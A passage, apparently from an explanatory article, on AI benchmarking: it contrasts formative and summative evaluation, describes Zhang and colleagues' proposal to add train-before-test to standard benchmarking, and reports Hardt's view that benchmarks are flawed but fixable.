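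That last use resembles what evaluation theory calls formative evaluation, which guides improvements to something still in development. Stanford AIMS Lab traces the term to Scriven (1967), who contrasted it with summative evaluation, a final judgment of whether something works. A formative test mainly needs to guide development in the right direction. A customer needs to know how often the product will be right, but train-before-test does not measure the product itself.

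Zhang and colleagues describe the role of train-before-test in slightly different ways. In the abstract on their institute's website, they recommend making it a default part of benchmarking. In the conference paper, they propose using it as standard alongside ordinary testing, as a complement rather than a replacement.

Hardt, who has since written a book on benchmarks, does not want to abandon them. He thinks they are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable", according to the summary in Quanta Magazine's interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied both where they went wrong and why they still drove progress.
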